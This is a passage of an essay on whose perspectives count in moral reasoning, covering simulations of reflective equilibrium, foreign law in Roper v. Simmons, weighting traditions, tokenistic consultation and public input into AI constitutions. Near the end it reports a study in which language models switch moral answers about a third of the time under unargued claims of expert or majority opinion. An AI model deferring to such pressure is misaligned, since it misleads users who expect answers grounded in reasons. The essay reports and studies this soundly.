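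Freivogel suspects that systematicity explains much of the agreement. Few theories are both short and rich in consequences, so reasoners who look for such theories have fewer to choose from. His checks support this. When systematicity had a weight of 0.55, the share of compatible pairs rose from 18 to 57 per cent. When it had a weight of 0.10 and faithfulness 0.44, the share rose only from 13 to 23 per cent, and average similarity hardly changed. But the reasoners in each pair have the same arguments and the same preference for tidy theories. Their agreement reflects that preference, which also led the trolley reasoner to abandon *s2*, and is not evidence that the theory they agree on is right.

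He also tested the more extreme charge that the method can justify anything. For each of 30 sets of arguments, he tried all 2,186 possible starting points. In a typical set, 870 led to a full equilibrium, but these produced only 22 different results, so reflection eliminates most combinations of views. For every sentence, however, some starting point led to accepting it and another led to rejecting it. A reasoner should therefore expect that a sufficiently different starting point would have reversed her verdict.

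Baumgaertner and Lassiter modelled the process differently and found even less agreement. Their agents judge cases one at a time. Each case has five yes-or-no features, which for a diagnosis might include whether the patient has asked and whether relatives nurse him. An agent's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. For some cases, the agent also has an intuition about whether to accept or reject them. When the rule and an intuition clash, the agent can move the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or put the case aside for later. Agents don't revise their decision on a case once they have sorted it.

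In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, each of the ten agents in a community is certain to reach an equilibrium. If the agents start with different rules, they reach nearly ten different equilibria. When they share a starting rule, a way of handling clashes, a ranking of the features, the number of intuitions and the order of the cases, they often reach only a few equilibria, but they are still not certain to reach the same one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider it very unlikely that real people would share so much.

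Their explanation is that two agents can respond differently to each clash, and the differences accumulate. More intuitions mean more clashes, so the agents diverged more as the number of intuitions grew. This matters for anyone who hopes to reach agreement by adding judgments from many places. The agents did converge more when the intuitions followed a common pattern, but this benefit disappeared once more than about a tenth of the cases came with an intuition.

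Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against ranking their model against the one by Beisbart and colleagues, since the two describe the method differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents cannot reopen a case, a limit chosen so that every individual would reach an equilibrium. This limit probably makes early accidents matter more than they would for a doctor who can change her mind. Their standard of success is also stricter than Freivogel's measures of compatibility and similarity, because they ask whether agents end with exactly the same rule. Both studies find that this happens in a minority of cases unless the agents share a great deal.

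Comparing the views the two doctors reach after reflection would mostly serve as a warning. If they reach the same conclusion from different starting points, each has some evidence that it doesn't depend only on their own upbringing, although it might still depend on something they share. If they disagree, they learn that their starting points may have determined their conclusions, but not which of them should change their mind.

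### How far reflection moves people

The complaint about conservatism needs a different test, since a reasoner's views might change a great deal without getting closer to anyone else's. Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compares the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds the smallest set of principles from which the initial commitments follow and accepts whatever those principles imply. The other keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives one up at random. Freivogel ran 11,250 simulations with two sets of weights and compared how much the reasoner's views changed, whether inconsistencies survived and how few principles she needed.

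With one set of weights, the model did worse than the timid procedures on distance and inconsistencies, and about as well on simplicity. With the other set, it did better on all three measures. Freivogel concludes that the method is not too conservative if account and systematicity have most of the weight.

This answers the charge that a reasoner must stay where she starts. It does not show that she moves in a good direction, since distance from the start measures only how much her views have changed. In the trolley example, the same preference for systematic theories makes her give up *s2*, which an outsider might consider her best judgment. A parochial principle such as "Whatever our grandparents did is right" can also be very systematic, because it is a single principle with many consequences.

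The results may not generalise either. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model across many more settings. They found that its behaviour depends crucially on details such as the number of sentences and the weights, and they declined to draw general conclusions about how well it performs.

### The filter before reflection

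All these calculations take the initial commitments as given, but someone has to decide what they are. Commitments in the model are by definition sentences that the reasoner accepts, and the doctor does not accept that the family should hear first. If she adds her colleague's judgment to her initial commitments, she treats it as something she believes, and if she refuses, the calculation never includes it.

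Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, compares the method to ordinary science. A scientist may dismiss an awkward observation as noise, and whether the dismissal is plausible depends partly on her current theory. A reasoner can dismiss the visitor's denial in the same way. If she has settled on *s4* and sees that it handles the judge and the bridge very well, his denial looks like confusion and she leaves it out. Her theory then keeps its score of 0.994 instead of dropping into a tie at 0.975. She may also feel more confident because she has considered an objection and judged it mistaken.

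The model takes both the list of sentences and the list of arguments as fixed before reflection begins, which raises the same difficulty for each. A skewed reasoner may leave out sentences that would never occur to her, or fail to see why her colleague thinks one thing follows from another.

Rawls's tests for considered judgments give the doctor no reason to exclude her colleague's judgment, since it passes them as well as her own does. If she still leaves it out, this will usually be because it seems wrong to her, and that impression comes from the views she was trying to examine. Holding both judgments to the same tests would prevent a double standard, but it would not make her accept his view.

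She could instead accept only that calm and well-informed doctors elsewhere judge that the family should hear first. She can believe this without sharing their judgment. But it has no logical connection with her principle by itself, so she needs an argument that links them. One candidate is a background theory that unexplained disagreement among competent judges should lower our confidence in a principle. If she holds such a theory, her colleague's judgment gives her some reason to be less confident in her principle, even though she rejects that judgment. Otherwise, someone would first have to persuade her of the theory, and she would judge the case for it by her existing standards.

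If someone else makes the choice, their filter replaces the doctor's. A language model's developer can insert the judgment into the model's instructions, so the model doesn't have to accept it first. But the model may then treat the judgment either as a commitment it has to account for or as a remark it can mention and ignore.

### What the colleague's judgment would need

The doctor's conclusion can change only if her colleague's judgment becomes one of the starting judgments she tries to stay faithful to, and she reflects again from there. His judgment must also conflict with the theory she would otherwise choose. If he says only that patients deserve kindness, her principle already allows for that, so agreeing with him gives her no reason to change it. The claim about relatives who nurse at night is more promising, because it may conflict with a rule that they must always wait.

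A single conflict may not be enough, because she can drop one isolated judgment with little loss. He should therefore supply several related judgments, along with a principle that explains both them and as many of her own as possible. A principle such as "whoever will carry the burden of care should know in time to prepare" might work, since it would cover his cases and also her sense that a patient needs time to arrange his affairs. Whether she then accepts a less tidy theory to keep both sets of judgments depends on the weights.

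Even if all this happens, the models can show only that she ends up with a different view. The score has no term for truth, so a corrupt judgment from abroad would affect it in the same way as a wise one. An addition that conflicts with a sound principle could make her view worse. Whether the change corrects a skew depends on the quality of the addition, which someone has to assess on other grounds.

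The models also leave out much of what the two doctors would do. They use very few sentences, while Freivogel mentions a real application of reflective equilibrium, to the precautionary principle, that easily involves more than a hundred. A hundred sentences allow more than 3 to the power of 100 possible positions. A simplified procedure can handle longer lists, but nobody could then check whether it had found the best state.

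The most important omission is conversation. No reasoner in these simulations hears from any other or learns that others have reached a different result, though people can carry out the method together as a dialogue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Freivogel cites two defenders of the method, T. M. Scanlon and Folke Tersman, who argue that known disagreement can disturb an equilibrium and send a person back to reflection. If the doctor finds that her colleague has reflected as carefully as she has and disagrees, she may no longer be in equilibrium.

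Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who told each other about their rules and decisions would converge much faster, and they point to courts, where earlier rulings constrain later ones. Precedent produces agreement by giving the first decisions extra influence. If the doctor's hospital decided first, its rule would probably become the precedent. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also expect influential agents to reduce the number of different views, which would be bad for a distant view if those agents all came from one place. Freivogel leaves open whether interaction would lead a group towards consensus or polarise it.

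## Who chooses the perspectives

So far one colleague has spoken for a whole tradition, and someone had to choose him. The hospital's committee could have invited a different foreign doctor who also tells patients first, and then claimed support from abroad. Some United States Supreme Court justices cite foreign law when they interpret the Constitution, and justices have accused each other of choosing sources in a similar way.

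### The juvenile death penalty

In *Roper v. Simmons*, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a state may execute someone for a murder he committed before he turned 18. Christopher Simmons was seven months short of that age when he broke into Shirley Crook's home, tied her up and threw her off a bridge. The Eighth Amendment forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and the Court interprets that phrase according to evolving standards of decency. On 1 March 2005, five of the nine justices held that such executions are unconstitutional.

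Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, relied first on American evidence. Thirty states did not allow the death penalty for juvenile offenders, and Kennedy argued that young people are less mature than adults, more open to pressure and less fixed in character. He then noted that the United States was the only country that still officially allowed the practice. Every country except the United States and Somalia had ratified the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which bans it. Seven other countries had executed juvenile offenders since 1990, but all had since abolished or disavowed the practice. Kennedy wrote that world opinion did not control the outcome but gave "respected and significant confirmation" to the Court's own conclusions.

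Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, and The New York Times reported that Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Clarence Thomas joined him. Some of his objections concern accuracy. He said the majority had checked whether American states actually carried out such executions, whatever their laws allowed, but had taken foreign governments at their word. He also suspected that most countries that kept the death penalty but exempted juveniles made the penalty mandatory for some crimes. He thought a ban might make sense there, but that this would show nothing about a system in which a jury can always spare a young defendant.

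Scalia's main complaint was that the Court used foreign opinion selectively. American courts go further than most in separating church and state, and he counted the United States among only six countries that allowed abortion on demand until the fetus could survive outside the womb. The justices had not reconsidered those rulings in the light of foreign opinion. Even the Convention on the Rights of the Child was awkward for the majority, since it forbids sentencing juveniles to life without parole as well as to death, and the majority had offered life without parole as a severe alternative to execution. Scalia said the Court should either reopen all these questions or stop citing foreign opinion, and he called citing it only when it agrees with the Court "sophistry".

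Scalia had already argued the point in public while the case was pending, in a televised debate with Justice Stephen Breyer at American University on 13 January 2005. He attacked the "arrogance" of judges who use international law to settle politically charged questions, according to The New York Times' *Justices Debate International Law on TV* (2005). He thought judges should follow what American society understood the Constitution to mean when it adopted the text, which leaves little room for what other countries think now. Breyer wanted to learn from foreign judges who had faced similar problems. He also hoped that a Supreme Court citation would strengthen foreign courts in dealings with their own legislators, a reason unrelated to the quality of those courts' reasoning. He was still defending the use of foreign law nine years later, as Albert (2014) reports in *U.S. Supreme Court Justice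 Stephen Breyer on Foreign Law*.

John Roberts gave the best-known form of the objection at his 2005 Senate confirmation hearing for Chief Justice. In his answer, printed in Opinio Juris' *Judge Roberts Hearing*, he first said that a German judge should not help shape law that binds Americans, because no American elected official had appointed or confirmed that judge. He then said that domestic precedent limits a judge, whereas somebody who searches the decisions of every country can find whatever he wants, which he compared to "looking out over a crowd and picking out your friends".

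Roberts credited the line to "somebody" speaking in another context. In *Foreign Law and the Denominator Problem*, the law professor Ernest Young traces it to Judge Harold Leventhal, who was talking about legislative history, the record of debates and reports behind a statute. Scalia also used it in *Roper*, but against the majority's choice of psychological studies. The complaint applies to any pool of material large and varied enough for a reader to find support for either side, and the world's moral traditions are such a pool.

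### Noses and reasons

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that opportunistic citation of foreign law does not discredit the practice of citing it. He points out that Scalia also accused the Court of following its own precedents opportunistically, and nobody concludes from this that judges should have no theory of precedent. Neither side in *Roper* had a theory of why foreign law should matter.

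In *Foreign Law and the Modern Ius Gentium*, Waldron borrows the Roman term *ius gentium*, the law of nations. The Romans used it for rules that they took to be common to many peoples. Waldron uses it for the answers that different legal systems have come to share to problems they all face. He compares this shared law to science. If a new disease appeared in the United States, health officials would be foolish to consult only American research. They would rely on results that many laboratories had checked and built upon, rather than copy one foreign laboratory, even though such a consensus can be wrong.

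On this view, a single French or Zimbabwean ruling deserves little weight, but a consensus among many courts may deserve a good deal. This partly answers Roberts, because a judge who can always find one foreign ruling that supports him cannot make many courts agree with him.

Waldron's approach still leaves room for choice in two places. He allows the inquiry to cover only countries whose legal systems we have reason to trust, just as health officials would ignore a disreputable laboratory, so someone has to decide which countries those are. He mentions *Reynolds v. United States* (1879), in which the Supreme Court wrote that polygamy had always been odious to the northern and western nations of Europe and belonged to the life of Asian and African peoples. The justices found a consensus by leaving out those who disagreed. Waldron also admits that no precise test defines the relevant consensus,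 so a judge may still choose the one he wants.

A consensus is also better evidence when its members reached it separately. Young notes that the European Union made abolishing the death penalty a condition of entry. Several countries' laws may therefore reflect a single EU decision, in which case treating each law as a separate finding would count the same evidence several times.

Young thinks the *Roper* majority did not do what Waldron describes in any case. A judge who looks abroad for persuasion studies the reasons behind a foreign rule, and may prefer a rule that only a minority of countries follow if the reasons for it are better. Kennedy mostly counted countries. He discussed only Britain in any detail, and gave the dates of its reforms rather than the arguments for them. He did say that world opinion rested largely on the instability of young people, but the Court already believed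 this. Young contrasts this with South Africa's Constitutional Court, which analyses foreign reasoning at length and sometimes rejects it.

If judges are counting, the result depends on whom they include. Young calls this the denominator problem, and the figures in the case illustrate it well:

| Who counts | Share that kept the juvenile death penalty |
| --- | --- |
| All 50 states | 20 of 50, or 40 per cent |
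| Only the states that had a death penalty | 20 of 38, or 53 per cent |
| Americans, by the law of their state | 42 per cent |
| Members of the United Nations | 1 of 191, or about half of one per cent |

Scalia preferred the second row because he thought that asking states without a death penalty about an exception for juveniles was like including the Amish in a survey about electric cars. Young adds that anyone who accepts this argument would also have to drop many of the foreign countries. Adding the rest of the world to the count makes a national practice that a narrow majority opposes look like an extreme outlier.

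American judges argue openly about a similar choice in obscenity law, which asks whether material offends the standards of the community. In 1973 the Supreme Court refused to treat the whole nation as the community, since people in Maine or Mississippi need not accept what people in Las Vegas tolerate. Those involved in these cases know that the community's boundary can decide the verdict, and Justice John Paul Stevens worried that prosecutors could stretch the boundary to suit themselves.

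### A rule of selection

In *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales* (2005), Gonzales says that anyone who uses foreign law should at least examine all the relevant sources, but that this is probably impossible. The world has more legal systems than the 191 members of the United Nations, and a lawyer would need reliable translations from each and some idea of whether its laws are enforced. In *Testimony of John O. McGinnis* (2009), the law professor John McGinnis considers a weighted average of every nation's law and says that computing it would take a scholar's whole career.

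Completeness would cure the problem, but it is more than the objection requires. A pollster does not ask everybody either. She avoids picking her friends by fixing how she will choose people before she knows their answers. A similar rule for outside judgments would have four parts:

1. Decide which kinds of question call for outside views before finding out what outsiders think about them.
2. Choose the sources by a criterion that does not refer to their conclusions.
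3. Report the sources that disagree, with their reasons.
4. State beforehand how much their agreement or disagreement will count.

The first part answers Scalia's complaint about church and state, because a court that adopted it for constitutional rights in general could not consult foreigners about executions and ignore them about school prayer. The second and third answer Roberts's complaint about friends. None of the three answers Roberts's point about the German judge. That matters more if the hospital gives outsiders' agreement a fixed weight than if it only listens to them, because a fixed weight would give them a share in the decision.

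The rule also has a loophole, because a well-informed judge can guess which conclusions a criterion will lead to even if the criterion doesn't mention them. This is true of "all democracies", "all countries with a similar legal tradition" and "all members of the United Nations". The best protection is probably to publish the results under several criteria and say whether they differ.

Publishing a rule for choosing perspectives also encourages people to try to influence its results. McGinnis worries that American interest groups would lobby foreign and international bodies for laws that would then change American law. If the hospital announced that it would give weight to every professional association that sent a statement, some campaigners would found associations in order to send one.

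### Inside a tradition

Once the committee has settled on the colleague's tradition, it still has to decide whose views represent it. It could define the tradition by country, religion, language or style of medical training, and each definition would bring in different people. Obscenity law raises a similar problem when courts have to decide which community's standards apply.

The committee also has to decide who speaks for a culture. Young cites polls which suggest that European countries abolished the death penalty although much of their public supported it, so a judge who asks European parliaments may get a different answer from one who asks European voters. In the colleague's country, senior doctors and patients under forty might disagree about telling the family. The committee is most likely to meet people who travel to conferences and speak its language. Young describes how judges from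 different countries now meet regularly and pick up each other's views. The committee might likewise be hearing the views of an international profession when it thinks it is hearing those of a distant culture.

McGinnis makes a similar point about international law professors, whose writings help establish what customary law is. He says those in the United States donate to one political party over the other by more than five to one. Scholars of a tradition know more about it than most of its members, but they may not be representative of those members.

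Every large tradition has dissenters, and a selector can err by leaving them out or by choosing only them. If the committee asks for *the* view of the colleague's tradition, it will hear from the majority or whoever holds office, and not from the doctors there who tell patients first. But those dissenters are also the easiest allies to pick. The committee could invite only them and truthfully but misleadingly report that experts from the other culture agree with the hospital. It would do better to ask how opinion divides within the tradition and what each side says against the other. Neuman warns that one moderate answer can hide several clusters of people with incompatible values, and one moderate spokesman can hide them too.

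Texts need similar care. Gonzales asks what a foreign law's technical terms mean, what the law was for and whether anyone enforces it consistently. McGinnis compares a foreign rule to the tip of an iceberg, which works because of the mass of social norms beneath it. A translated code of ethics might say that doctors should inform the family first but leave out that relatives nurse the patient at night, because every reader in that country knows it. A code may also describe what officials wanted doctors to do when they wrote it, and doctors may ignore it.

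### Five weightings of the same views

Suppose the committee has done all this well and knows how opinion divides in three traditions. The numbers are invented. In tradition A, 70 per cent of people would tell the patient first and the rest would tell the family first. In B, 40 per cent would tell the patient first, and in C, 20 per cent. If the traditions have weights *a*, *b* and *c*, overall support for telling the patient first is

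(70*a* + 40*b* + 20*c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

The committee chooses whichever option has more than half the support.

| Rule | Weights of A, B and C | Support for patient first | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 60, 30, 10 | 56 per cent | Patient first |
| Equal shares | 1, 1, 1 | 43 per cent | Family first |
| Stake, measured by share of the hospital's patients | 48, 40, 12 | 52 per cent | Patient first |
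| Expertise, measured by share of published work | 80, 15, 5 | 63 per cent | Patient first |
| Past exclusion: population, but C counts four times because earlier committees ignored it | 60, 30, 40 | 48 per cent | Family first |

Opinions are the same in every row. The average can fall anywhere between 20 and 70 per cent depending on the weights, so a selector who is free to choose them can get either result.

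Small decisions about how to apply a rule can also change the outcome. Under past exclusion, the choice flips when C counts more than three times, and the history of exclusion gives no basis for choosing between three and four. Under equal shares, someone could argue that A is really two traditions, which would produce a tie, or three, which would favour telling the patient first. Under stake, the committee might let each tradition cast all its weight for its majority view. Support for telling the patient first would then be 48 per cent instead of 52, and the dissenters in B would lose the decision because they were counted as agreeing with B's majority.

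The rules rest on competing reasons for hearing people. Weighting by population treats every person as equal, but it lets the prejudices of a large tradition outvote everyone else, which is the danger that outside views were supposed to reduce. Equal shares protect small traditions but give a person in C six times the influence of a person in A. Weighting by stake suits the people Sen would hear because the decision is partly theirs. Weighting by expertise suits those he would hear because they may see something the group has missed, but the measure in the table favors traditions that publish. If the committee measured years spent nursing the dying at home, B might lead. Weighting by past exclusion corrects an earlier wrong, so the committee must judge who did wrong and how much correction is due.

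A committee can't avoid choosing how to weight people, because adding up whatever responses arrive gives more weight to those who are readier to respond. Every weighting depends on a contestable view about who should count. A weighting can still be fair or unfair, and the committee can defend its choice with reasons, but not by claiming that it only counted the responses.

Some conclusions hold however the traditions are weighted, much as they do in Sen's partial ordering. If most people in each of the three traditions rejected the option of telling nobody, no choice of positive weights could reverse that result, although adding a fourth tradition might.

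The committee could also treat outsiders as a source of arguments rather than votes, which Young would call persuasion. An argument is equally good whether it comes from a tradition of a thousand people or a billion, so population would not matter. But the committee's attention is limited, and dividing it among traditions is a kind of weighting. Gonzales complained that the government's lawyers have only so many pages in a brief, so discussing a recent Chilean case might mean leaving out an older American one.

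### What AI developers have tried

Developers of language models face all these choices, usually at a larger scale. Neuman observes that common training methods contain a political philosophy even if no one intends it, because someone decides whose example answers and ratings to use, and whether the model should follow average opinion, experts, basic rights or the interests of the most vulnerable. He adds that a policy of discrimination might be popular without being just, so training a model to reflect its raters' views accurately satisfies a procedure but doesn't ensure that those views are just.

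The best-known attempt to give the public some of the choice is Collective Constitutional AI, a project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project that Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described in a 2024 paper of the same name. The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and added their own, producing more than 1,100 statements and 38,000 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, merged similar statements and turned the widely supported ones into a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The organisers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

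The exercise changed who wrote the principles, but all the participants lived in one country, so it is a careful example of closed impartiality. The organisers also kept only statements that appealed to both main opinion groups among the participants. They dropped one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, which are the two doctors' positions in general form. Keeping only shared ground removes exactly the disagreement that a distant perspective would bring, along with each side's reasons.

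The PRISM dataset, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, covers a wider area. They asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers, and they recorded who each person was, which most ratings datasets omit. Researchers can therefore group the ratings by country, age or religion and see what changes, as in the table above. Kirk and colleagues concluded that it matters which people set the norms. The conversations were in English and many participants lived in Britain or the United States, so the respondents from distant countries were people able and willing to chat with a machine in English for a fee.

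Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, thinks this kind of consultation leaves the main problem in place. In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024), he argues that when a few companies train models towards one set of values, they repeat a colonial habit of treating one morality as absolute. He wants developers to open their models so communities can adapt them, to open the process to society, and to admit kinds of knowledge that the dominant institutions have excluded. He draws on the Hindu idea of *viśeṣa-dharma*, duties that depend on a person's particular circumstances. Under his proposal, a hospital in the colleague's country could adjust a model to its own practice instead of hoping that a distant company had given that practice proper weight.

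This would avoid the averaging in the table, since A, B and C need not share a model. It might also make each model more parochial, because if each community tunes its model to its own morality, the doctor's model will reflect views the doctor already holds. Varshney's openness to excluded knowledge could prevent this, but only if communities admit each other's views as well as their own. Dissenters inside a community would also depend on whoever does the tuning to include their views.

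Companies have since reported some consultations of their own. In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of an exercise in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers to contested questions. It compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they did not, OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on and revised some passages. When Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution in January 2026, it said that it had asked outside experts and earlier versions of its model for comments. In doing so, it also chose to give experts' views extra weight and to let a model help select the perspectives.

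### Four selectors

The developer is the obvious party to choose the perspectives, because it controls the training and can be held responsible for the outcome. But it has commercial reasons to prefer perspectives that do not upset customers or regulators, and its staff tend to know best the traditions they grew up in. It resembles a judge who relies on whatever foreign law the parties happen to cite, a practice Gonzales thought at least looks capricious. A published selection rule would help more than good intentions, because outsiders could check whether the developer had followed it.

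A randomly chosen public panel is harder to accuse of favouritism. But if its members come from the developer's home country, they will probably share that country's blind spots. A panel of the hospital's neighbours might never think of the colleague. A random panel seems better suited to deciding between weightings, which depends on what people owe each other, than to listing the traditions the hospital has overlooked.

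Members of a tradition know best when somebody has misdescribed it. For example, a colleague from the tradition could tell a committee that the translated code it is using is out of date. But letting a tradition choose its own representatives usually means letting its existing leaders choose them, and they have reasons to present it as united. Whoever selects the perspectives could reserve some places for members who disagree with the leadership and let them choose their own speakers. The leaders may object, with some justification, that this is outside interference, but leaving the dissenters out would favour the leaders.

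A language model could search for relevant traditions faster than a committee, and might suggest some that the committee's members had not heard of. But it would tend to suggest traditions that have left many documents, and to choose spokespeople whose views it can easily express. A reasoner can dismiss an unwelcome judgment before reflection starts, and here the same filtering would happen even earlier, when the model chooses whom to ask. If the model then also played those people, nobody else would have chosen the perspectives or spoken for them.

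Different selectors can do different parts of the work. For the hospital, a model might propose a long list of traditions, and the committee could add others that its patients come from. Members of each tradition would choose its speakers, with places for dissenters, and a panel of patients and relatives would decide the weights before anyone had heard the answers. The committee would still appoint the panel and set the agenda. If the hospital published those decisions, a patient's family could at least object that their tradition was missing.

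## What makes an inclusion tokenistic

A hospital can use a fair, published rule to choose whom to hear and still ignore what they say. The colleague might fly in, speak for twenty minutes and fly home. The committee might then issue the rule it had already drafted and name him among the people it consulted. Many views are rejected, but the list wouldn't show whether anyone had considered his.

An inclusion is tokenistic if the conclusion would have been the same whatever reasons had been offered for the included perspective. The conclusion includes a committee's verdict, its confidence, the exceptions it allows and the drawbacks it admits. When a committee honestly rejects a colleague's view, it has examined the colleague's reasons and can say why it found them too weak, and better reasons would have changed its conclusion.

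The definition doesn't depend on motive, since a well-meaning committee may hear him only after its last chance to amend the rule. People also don't have to keep an open mind about everything. The hospital would rightly refuse to hide diagnoses to sell more treatment, whatever anyone said. It owes nobody a hearing on that, and any hearing it did hold would be a token.

### Participation without influence

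The best-known account of tokenism in public decisions is a paper on American city planning, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). It ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. Arnstein drew on federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, including Model Cities, on which she had advised the government. In the bottom two kinds, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretend to involve people. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism, because citizens may speak but officials keep the right to decide. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens a real share of the decision.

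Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven where officials presented a grant proposal that residents had no part in writing. To prove that residents had participated, the officials asked for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic. An observer said it was a little like asking who favours motherhood. In surveys, poor mothers asked for small playgrounds, not knowing that free health insurance might have been an option. The committee would repeat this mistake if it asked the colleague only how soon after the patient the family should hear.

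Arnstein's example from Denver went better. Planners there assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This happened through consultation, which Arnstein classes as tokenism because it doesn't guarantee that officials will take people's ideas into account. Her rungs therefore measure what citizens can insist on, although officials sometimes listen without being forced to.

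People with power can also change a decision without persuading anyone. If the colleague held half the committee's seats, he could trade his votes on parking for a clause about families, and nobody would have to consider his reasons. Unlike the hospital's own patients, he has no claim to a share in the decision, so the test for him is whether his reasons could have influenced the committee.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) make a similar complaint about AI in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, which warns against "participation-washing". People already take part in machine learning as workers, by labelling images or generating data as they browse, often without consent or pay. Participation as consultation is short-term, and it can be just for show when experts run workshops and then disregard the recommendations. Participation as justice would need long partnerships,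 which are hard for a company to reconcile with selling one product everywhere.

According to *Participatory AI* (2025), researchers who applied Arnstein's ladder to recent work on participation in AI found that most of it informs or consults people without sharing control. *The urban right to AI* (2026) counts user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports as tokenistic when they give people no enforceable right to influence the result. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) recommends a ledger that traces what each contribution changed, because governance frameworks rarely tie community input to changes in a system. Such a ledger would need to record refusals and the reasons for them. Otherwise, a developer who accepted every contribution would have a better record than one who listened and sometimes disagreed.

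### Four cases

Whether the committee weighed the colleague's reasons and whether it changed its conclusion are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

| Case | What the committee does | Tokenistic? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighed and changed | It hears that relatives who nurse at night need early warning, finds that many of its own patients go home to such care, and requires staff to offer a family meeting the same day | No |
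| Weighed and unchanged | It makes the same check, finds that nearly all its patients stay on wards where nurses do the night work, and keeps its rule | No |
| Not weighed and unchanged | It hears him after printing the rule and adds a sentence about international perspectives | Yes |
| Changed without being weighed | It fears being called prejudiced and adopts "family first" before he has explained it | Yes |

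The last row is mere compliance, which people don't usually call tokenism. But the committee would have done the same if he had given terrible reasons or none, so his reasons could not have made a difference. Complying is also a poor way to adopt his view, because he might have told them when doctors in his tradition make exceptions.

In 2016 the Canadian federal cabinet approved an expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline, which several First Nations opposed. The government had a constitutional duty to consult them. In *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018), the Federal Court of Appeal quashed the approval, partly because the environmental assessment was flawed and partly because officials had only listened to Indigenous concerns, recorded them and passed them on. The officials saw themselves as "note-takers", according to OKT Law's *Tsleil Waututh and Transmountain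 a second crude awakening for Canada*. The consultation was inadequate even though the notes were accurate, because nobody had discussed what to do about the concerns.

The government consulted again, and in 2019 the cabinet approved the pipeline a second time. The Federal Court of Appeal (2020) upheld this decision. The judges said that decision-makers may reject concerns "only after informed reflection and for good reason". They added that Indigenous peoples have no veto, so an unchanged outcome does not prove that consultation failed. Among the signs of a proper process, they listed written reasons that show what impact the concerns had. The cabinet had also added new protective measures and amended the project's conditions.

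This is good evidence that two very different processes can lead to the same verdict, but weaker evidence that the cabinet had an open mind the second time. The First Nations who sued argued that the government had decided in advance because it now owned the pipeline company. The judges found no evidence of that, but they were deciding whether the cabinet could reasonably have thought its consultation adequate, which is an easier standard to meet.

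Language models seem prone to mere compliance. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models moral questions from a benchmark (a standard test), each with two possible answers. They then added a claim that experts or most people favoured one answer, without any argument for it. Models that had first given the benchmark's answer switched 37.1 per cent of the time when a strongly worded claim favoured the other answer, and models that had first given the other answer switched 36.8 per cent of the time when such a claim favoured the benchmark's.

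Kim and Flanigan conclude that models do not distinguish helpful from harmful pressure on moral questions. This may claim too much, because without pressure the models agreed with the benchmark only 50.3 per cent of the time, which is about chance. A model whose answers are unrelated to the benchmark's cannot be expected to distinguish pressure towards the benchmark from pressure away from it. The models were also mostly older or small, and the rate of switching varied from about 10 per cent for one to 68 per cent for another. The amount of switching is still worrying, since the models had received no reasons to weigh.

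### Tests of effect

We can say that a language model weighs reasons if its answer depends on what they are and changes more for good reasons than for bad ones. A reader could test this without looking inside the model, by asking it many times whom to tell first about one patient's diagnosis and varying what it receives from the colleague each time. The table shows the percentage of answers that advise telling the family first, with invented numbers for a model of each kind.

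| What the model receives | Weighed and changed | Weighed and unchanged | Not weighed and unchanged | Changed without being weighed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the colleague | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| His view with his actual reasons | 45 | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| His view with a weak reason: relatives are easier to reach by telephone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| His view with an invented, decisive reason: this patient has asked in writing for his wife to hear first | 90 | 90 | 10 | 45 |
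| His actual reasons, credited to a doctor at the user's own hospital | 45 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Comparing the top two rows shows whether including the perspective made a difference, provided the reader asks the model often enough. With 100 answers per row, a model whose true rate is 10 per cent could easily score anywhere from 4 to 16 by chance. The comparison cannot separate weighing from compliance, or honest rejection from neglect, because the two columns in each pair have the same entries in these rows. It can also miss a real influence. If the model has already learned from its training text that relatives need early warning, removing the colleague's statement may change nothing, even though the point influences every answer.

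A hospital cannot run this test on its committee because its members can't forget what he said. They could write down their views before he speaks and compare them with their views afterwards, but writing them down might make the members more stubborn.

Replacing the colleague's reasons is more informative. A model that still defers to him when his reason is weak is merely complying, and one that ignores a decisive reason, such as the patient's own written request, is not using what he says. But the request only supplies a fact that the doctor's own principle already covers, so a model could respond to it and still ignore an unfamiliar moral reason, such as the thought that an illness belongs to the family. The tester also has to decide which reasons are weak, and may judge by the standards of her own culture.

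The order and attribution of the views should affect the model's answer less than their content does. If the model sides with whichever doctor it reads last, something other than the doctors' reasons is influencing its answer. But a stable answer is weak evidence that the model considered those reasons, since a model that ignored both doctors would be stable too.

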